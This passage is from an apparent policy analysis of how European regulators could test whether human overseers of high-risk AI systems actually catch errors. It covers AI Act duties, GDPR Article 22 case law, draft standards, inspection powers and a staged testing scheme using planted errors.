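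Article 14 also places this duty on the provider, although the deployer controls many of the causes. The software company can add a warning to the screen, but it can't reduce a referee's caseload, remove a target for rulings per day or protect someone who rejects too many drafts. The agency can, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. The agency's duty to provide "necessary support" might cover workload, but that again depends on interpretation.

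Proving the bias in one case would be difficult, because a referee who approves a wrong draft may not have known the rule it broke. The two-step test, which records answers before and after the AI's advice, can separate bias from ignorance across many cases, but an approval log can't because it contains only the final decision. A provider that wanted to show more than an on-screen warning would therefore need to run an experiment.

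### Draft standards on human oversight

The relevant standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry ran until 7 October, according to DIN.

The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on "Testing for automation bias". This is the clearest sign so far that following the standard could involve more than a written warning. The headings don't show who would take the test, whether it would include wrong AI outputs, or what result would pass. The testing clause is short, since it shares a page with the awareness clause and the start of the next topic.

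Two other clauses cover the competence of the people who review matches in remote biometric identification and their independence from each other. Requiring independent checks would matter a great deal for the two-person rule, because independence makes the difference between catching 60% and 84% of false matches in the example above. The draft also covers reviews of who holds oversight roles, and cases in which real-time intervention is technically impossible.

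BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as primarily for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it could also affect deployers. VDE, a German engineering association, described plans for an earlier version in which providers would list competency requirements for overseers in the instructions for use. If the benefits tool's instructions required referees to recognise when a draft left out a relevant document, the agency would find it harder to argue that a general AI course had made them competent.

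The final text could arrive quickly, because the European standards organisations agreed in October 2025 that a draft AI Act standard could go straight to publication after a positive vote in the public enquiry, without the usual formal vote, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. But publication doesn't create a presumption of conformity. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286, on quality management, as not harmonised, although its approval vote closed in June 2026. The risk management standard, which bears on how providers test their systems, was still a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry.

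### Human involvement under the GDPR

European law already has a rule against token human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, laws that authorise such decisions, and explicit consent. An organisation that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the software recommends.

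European data protection authorities closed this loophole in their guidelines, which require that a reviewer's involvement be meaningful and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) applies similar criteria when a contract or consent permits a fully automated decision. The person affected can still demand human intervention, and that intervention must also be meaningful.

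Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud, and the company maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the decisions as automated. It found that Uber had described a review procedure without showing that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Having a loan officer make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

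These cases make it less likely that European judges would accept a signature as proof of oversight, but they don't establish a duty to measure error detection. Under Article 22, a court decides whether a person really took part in the decision. A referee who reads every file carefully and has full power to reject drafts would probably count as meaningfully involved, even if they missed most of the errors. The AI Act goes further by requiring competent overseers and systems that people can oversee effectively. The EDPS warns that adding a person to an automated process isn't enough by itself, so its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats human oversight as one control within a wider system of governance.

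### A verdict on each article

Documents can satisfy Article 4 if they record measures the organisation actually took. The article does not require any individual to reach a particular level of AI literacy, and the Commission accepts internal training records. The minimum an organisation must do is still open to interpretation, because its measures have to fit its staff and how they use AI.

A file that only describes features probably does not satisfy Article 14. The text clearly requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively and that the provider test for compliance before sale. The more convincing interpretation is that these tests must include people trying to catch errors. A provider could still show compliance through documents alone if the file contained the results of a sound trial.

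Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, so certificates alone can't satisfy it if the people who hold them lack that competence. The Act doesn't specify how a deployer should establish competence or how many errors a competent overseer may miss, so an agency with experienced referees and no test results might well persuade a court that it had complied. Its position would be much worse if a test had shown that those referees missed most wrong drafts and the agency had left them in charge anyway.

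## How a regulator could tell working oversight from documented oversight

Suppose two recruitment firms use the same AI tool to recommend whether to interview each job applicant, and an overseer at each firm approves or overturns every recommendation. The first firm's overseer catches 90% of the tool's wrong recommendations and the second firm's catches 60%. Both overseers hold the same training certificate. If an inspector visits one of the firms without knowing which, there is a 50% chance that it is the one with the better overseer. Finding the certificate doesn't change that chance, because the inspector would have found it at either firm.

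Evidence helps the inspector only if it is more likely when oversight works than when it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if oversight works ÷ chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

If every firm has certificates, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same. If 95% of firms with working oversight had certificates, and 90% of other firms did too, finding one would raise the probability that a firm's oversight works from 50% to about 51%.

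A test can change an inspector's confidence far more. With 30 planted errors and a pass mark of 24, an overseer who catches 90% of errors passes about 97% of the time, and one who catches 60% passes about 2% of the time. An inspector who starts out 50% confident that a firm's oversight works would therefore be about 98% confident after a pass and about 3% confident after a fail. An inspector who thought that only one firm in ten had working oversight would still be about 86% confident after a pass.

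Some firms' oversight will fall between working and merely documented. An overseer who catches 75% of errors would pass about 35% of the time, so the authority has to decide in advance whether 75% is good enough. The test must also include correct recommendations and limit how many of them an overseer may overturn.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests for human oversight to fall between simple checklists and full experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has had adequate training and been told about the tendency to trust AI too much. Checklists are cheap, and auditors already use them. The main objection is that an auditor using one can certify oversight that doesn't work. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, since Article 14 could generate endless items, from the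 skills an overseer needs to the longest shift they may work.

Both recruitment firms could tick nearly every box. Checklists are better at exposing broken oversight than at confirming that oversight works, because a missing item can be much more informative than a full list. For example, an overseer with no way to overturn a recommendation can't stop any errors.

In an experiment, overseers monitor the AI for a set period while researchers record which errors the overseers detect and whether they intervene correctly. Researchers can also compare different screens or working conditions. Langer and colleagues object that such studies need people trained in psychology or related fields, and that the results may not carry over to other settings. For example, overseeing a self-driving car takes long periods of vigilance, while overseeing a hiring tool may take ethical judgement. One study may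 also not be enough, so standards might have to wait for reviews that combine many studies.

They suggest using both methods, with an experiment where the checklist result isn't clear enough. But a firm with perfect paperwork will get a very clear result whether or not its overseers can catch errors. An authority would do better to choose firms for testing by the harm their errors could cause, and to add some at random.

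Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a firm can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option. Setting the pass mark beforehand makes this harder, because a firm whose overseer catches 19 errors can't claim that 19 was all anyone could expect.

### Four proposals

Ben Green's survey of 41 policy documents showed how widely governments rely on human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that they should stop treating it as a protection, because people can't reliably do what the policies require and the policies make flawed algorithms look safe. Under his proposal, an agency that wanted to adopt an algorithm would have to justify its use in writing and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. If no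 such evidence existed, the agency would have to run experiments in which people work with the algorithm. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

Green also gives regulators a reason not to set a minimum override rate. Under guidance from data protection authorities, a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often, which encourages overrides. But in the experiments Green cites, people tended to override algorithms in ways that made decisions worse. Green concludes that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

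*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposed AI Act, recommends testing oversight empirically for every high-risk application, giving overseers feedback on past decisions, and rewriting Article 14 to acknowledge that people often struggle to judge an algorithm's recommendations. The final Article 14 partly meets the third recommendation by naming automation bias, but it contains no explicit duty to test overseers. The first two recommendations could share some work, because both require someone to establish which past decisions were wrong.

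The legal scholar Johann Laux argues for "institutionalised distrust", which means building institutions to withstand overseers who may lack competence or have bad incentives. EDPS summarises his six principles: organisations justify their use of the system in detail, auditors and similar supervisors serve limited terms, several people share decisions, each body has a narrow mandate, people can go to court, and organisations are open about how oversight works. Openness includes publishing the results of tests of overseers. The principles can conflict. Replacing auditors every few years makes it harder for a firm to win them over, but it also removes people who have learned how its system fails.

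Sharing a decision among several people may achieve little if they all have the same priorities. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with an AI's recommendations. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A second overseer from the same firm might therefore approve the same unfair recommendations as the first.

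EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine the overseers as well as the software. Auditors would look at how far overseers depend on the system, whether they see its answer before forming their own, whether they have enough time, and whether the organisation welcomes challenges. EDPS also suggests inserting simulated anomalies into ordinary work, modelled on the threat images shown to airport screeners, and calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs. It doesn't propose a particular measure or pass mark, so a regulator would have to choose both.

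### What European authorities may do now

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, will enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Their powers come from Article 74 of the Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page), which extends the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems and to everyone the Act covers, including deployers. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, well before the duties in Articles 14 and 26 take effect.

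Article 14 of the 2019 regulation, which shares only its number with the AI Act's article on oversight, sets out the minimum powers that each country must give its authorities. According to the text on EUR-Lex (2024), they include powers to:

- demand documents, data and information on compliance
- inspect sites without warning and enter business premises
- acquire samples of a product under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them
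- order a firm to correct a breach, withdraw a product from the market and impose penalties

The AI Act also gives authorities full access, where needed, to a provider's documentation and the data used to train and test a high-risk system. Authorities can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and testing or auditing based on the provider's data and documents has already proved insufficient.

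Although none of these powers mentions testing people, an authority could probably test whether a provider's system meets Article 14 of the AI Act. It could acquire a copy of the tool that drafts benefit rulings, recruit volunteers with a referee's usual background and count how many wrong drafts they catch. The volunteers would consent to take part, and the test would examine the provider's product.

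Testing the agency's own referees is harder to do legally. An inspector could demand logs, staff rosters and any existing test results, and could invite referees to take a test. But the power to use a cover identity is for acquiring products, and it doesn't clearly allow an inspector to file a fictitious appeal. Filing one might also break national law.

The authority could argue that the agency must produce information on whether its overseers are competent, because this is "information on compliance". The agency could reply that handing over information is different from making an employee sit a test, and that authorities must use their powers proportionately and respect fundamental rights and data protection law. The agency has the better argument, and an authority that imposed a compulsory test under current law would take a considerable legal risk.

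In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how the Act unevenly divides responsibility for reducing automation bias between providers and deployers. The inspection powers are also uneven, because the Act's special rights of access to data and documentation apply only to providers.

The July 2026 amendments gave stronger powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act. The Office supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its inspectors may ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers, and it may appoint outside auditors. An inspector could ask an overseer how they check a recommendation. A good answer would show that the overseer knows the procedure, but they could still miss errors.

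These powers apply to a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If a model developer sold the benefits tool directly, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would still supervise the agency. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments that the Office then makes binding. A provider could commit to running trials with people and reporting the results. This would need no new law, but the provider would have to offer it.

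A compulsory blind test of a deployer's staff would probably need legislation. The law would have to authorise inspectors to place test cases in ordinary work, and protect both the staff and the people whose real cases are in the same queue. The EU could amend the Act. A member state might also be able to legislate alone, because the 2019 regulation lists only the minimum powers that authorities must have. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 26 could describe the evidence of competence that authorities expect, but they couldn't create a power to test anyone.

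Authorities would also need people who can run such tests. In *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, a legal commentary written before the amendments, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out that enforcement is spread across many bodies. Financial supervisors will generally oversee banks' use of AI in financial services, and data protection authorities will often oversee its use by police and border agencies. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou doubt that data protection authorities, which already struggle with their workload, will have the capacity for this. Few of these bodies are likely to employ anyone who can write a realistic error into a loan decision or a benefits ruling, so a shared team would make sense.

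### An inspection in four stages

An authority could test oversight in four stages, leaving the most expensive test for later and stopping once it has a clear answer.

| Stage | What the inspector needs | Basis in current law |
|---|---|---|
| Compare approvals with the time available | Logs and staff rosters | Power to demand documents and data |
| Request detection and false-alarm rates | Test results and test design | The same power, if the firm has run tests |
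| Re-review past approvals | Case files and independent experts | Probably the same power, within data protection law |
| Run an outside blind test | Test cases in the ordinary queue | The firm's consent, or a new law |

The first stage is to calculate whether the overseers have enough time to review the tool's recommendations. Suppose a recruitment firm has three overseers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, and the tool makes 2,160 recommendations a day. That leaves 30 seconds for each recommendation. If reading an application properly takes at least five minutes, the overseers can read at most 216 a day, a tenth of the total. Even if they caught every error in those, they would catch only about a tenth of all errors, unless something directed them to the doubtful cases. This calculation is harder to fake than logged review times, because a firm can't easily invent employees. It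 can show that proper review was impossible, but not that overseers with enough time recognise mistakes.

In the second stage, the inspector asks for the firm's own test results. These should include raw counts of how many errors the overseers caught, how many they missed, and how many correct recommendations they passed or overturned. The inspector also needs to know what kinds of error the test included, who decided the right answers, which version of the AI was in use, and whether the overseers knew they were being tested.

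The firm should list every test it has run, because otherwise it could show only the best one. An overseer who catches 75% of errors has about a 35% chance of passing the 30-error test once, but about a 72% chance of passing at least one of three such tests. The law doesn't clearly require deployers to run these tests, so a firm with no results hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. If testing became normal, a lack of results would be a stronger warning sign.

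The third stage doesn't depend on the firm's own tests. Suppose overseers approved 9,700 recommendations last month and overturned 300. Independent experts re-review 500 of the approvals and find ten errors, which suggests the overseers missed about 194. The experts also re-review 100 of the overturned recommendations and find that the overseers were right to overturn 60, which suggests they caught about 180 errors. The estimated detection rate is 180 out of 374, or 48%.

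That estimate is based on real errors, which is a great advantage over planted ones, but it is imprecise. Allowing only for chance in the ten missed errors, the detection rate could be from about 34% to 63%. The experts may also miss errors that the overseers missed, or have to work from incomplete files. By the time they find a mistake, the applicant has lost the interview, though the authority can ask the firm to contact the applicant.

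Inspectors need samples of both approved and overturned recommendations. If experts found only one wrong approval in 500, the overseers might have caught nearly every error, or the AI might rarely be wrong. The overturned recommendations help distinguish these possibilities because they show how many errors the overseers caught. The EDPS recommends that samples represent different groups of people and include more of the risky or uncertain cases. Inspectors who do this must weight the results to match the firm's ordinary mix of cases, or their estimate will be wrong.

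In the last stage, an outside body places its own test cases in the firm's ordinary queue, with safeguards like those in a seeded-error audit. This shows how overseers perform under their usual workload on errors that their employer didn't choose. A few people at the firm would have to help insert the cases, but the overseers and their managers shouldn't know which cases are tests or when they will arrive.

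A single pass mark can hide a serious weakness. If the 30 errors are split evenly among six kinds, an overseer who misses all five recommendations based on an expired licence, but catches everything else, scores 25 and passes. The authority could set a separate minimum for the most harmful kinds of error, although it would need more than five of each to measure reliably how well overseers catch them. A blind test also can't show how overseers would handle a kind of error that nobody thought to plant, or whether a low score is due to the person, the screen or the workload.

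An inspector who finds in the first stage that proper review is impossible can order changes without testing anyone. Firms that do well in the first three stages should still face some chance of a blind test, because they supply most of the evidence in those stages.

### Cost and gaming

A testing requirement could hurt small firms most, and Langer and colleagues warn that legal uncertainty could put some of them off using AI at all. A test with 30 wrong and 120 correct recommendations, at five minutes each, takes 12.5 hours, and most of that is work the reviewers would do anyway if the correct ones are real cases. Writing the errors and agreeing on the right answers costs more than taking the test, but one set could serve many firms that use the same tool to fill similar jobs. A set about warehouse workers would be of little use to a firm that recruits surgeons. A firm that handles only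 50 recommendations a year could have an expert re-review all of them instead.

Under the 2019 regulation, member states may let authorities recover their costs, including the cost of testing, from firms that have broken the rules. Firms that comply wouldn't pay these costs, though they would still lose some staff time.

A firm that knows the date of an inspection can also make a pass less informative by putting its best overseer on duty and halving the workload that week. Suppose this lets half of the firms with poor oversight pass, instead of 2%. A pass would then raise the probability that a firm's oversight works from 50% to just 66%. The authority should therefore choose the overseers and the dates, and check afterwards that staffing and workload during the test matched those of an ordinary month.

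### Privacy, workers and blame

Re-reviewing past cases means showing outsiders the personal details of people who never agreed to it. Experts can often work without names and addresses, but they still need the fact that exposes an error, such as a health condition that explains a gap in someone's career. Blind tests can avoid much of this problem by using invented applicants. For re-reviews, the authority should sample only as many cases as it needs and keep the files within a small group.

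Test scores are also personal information about the overseers. The authority needs the firm's overall rate but usually doesn't need individual scores. The firm may need them to decide who needs more training, but a law could stop it from dismissing anyone over a single result. The law should also let overseers challenge the answer key. Under the 2019 regulation, a firm normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it, but the regulation gives no such right to an employee whose score led to the action.

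Blame tends to fall on the person closest to the decision. EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed human operators. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

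The Act makes the provider or deployer responsible for oversight, so fines for weak oversight should fall on them. EDPS recommends investigating the causes of a failure, including procedures, screens and communication. An authority could require the firm to do this before disciplining anyone.

Green's deeper objection is that relying on human oversight, even if it worked reliably, would let the leaders who chose a bad system and the companies that sold it escape responsibility. Better testing doesn't remove this objection. If 96 of every 100 matches are false, as in the Detroit figure, an overseer who catches 90% of the false ones and never rejects a true match will still let through about ten false matches for every four true ones. That overseer would probably pass the 30-error test, but the police still shouldn't use the system. An authority should therefore assess the AI's accuracy first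 and not accept a good oversight score as an excuse for a bad result.

### Removing the human to avoid the test

If testing is troublesome, firms may remove the overseer instead. For a high-risk system, the firm would still have a duty under the Act to assign competent overseers. Removing the reviewer could also bring the decision under the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions. The risk is greater with systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, because a firm could legally drop human review of many of them. This would remove some protection, since even an overseer who catches only 60% of errors prevents some harm.

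Removing human review would not always be a loss. If overseers have 30 seconds per case and catch almost nothing, ending their review removes very little protection, and the firm could spend the money it saves on handling appeals properly. People would also know that no one had checked the decision, which might make them more likely to challenge it.

EDPS suggests that deployers should presume a system is operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This principle could weaken the incentive to remove overseers. A regulator could go further and, unless a firm can show that its human review catches errors, judge the AI as if nobody were checking its output. A firm would then gain nothing by dismissing an untested overseer. If its overseers did well in a test, it could use the result to justify running a less accurate system, within limits set by the regulator.
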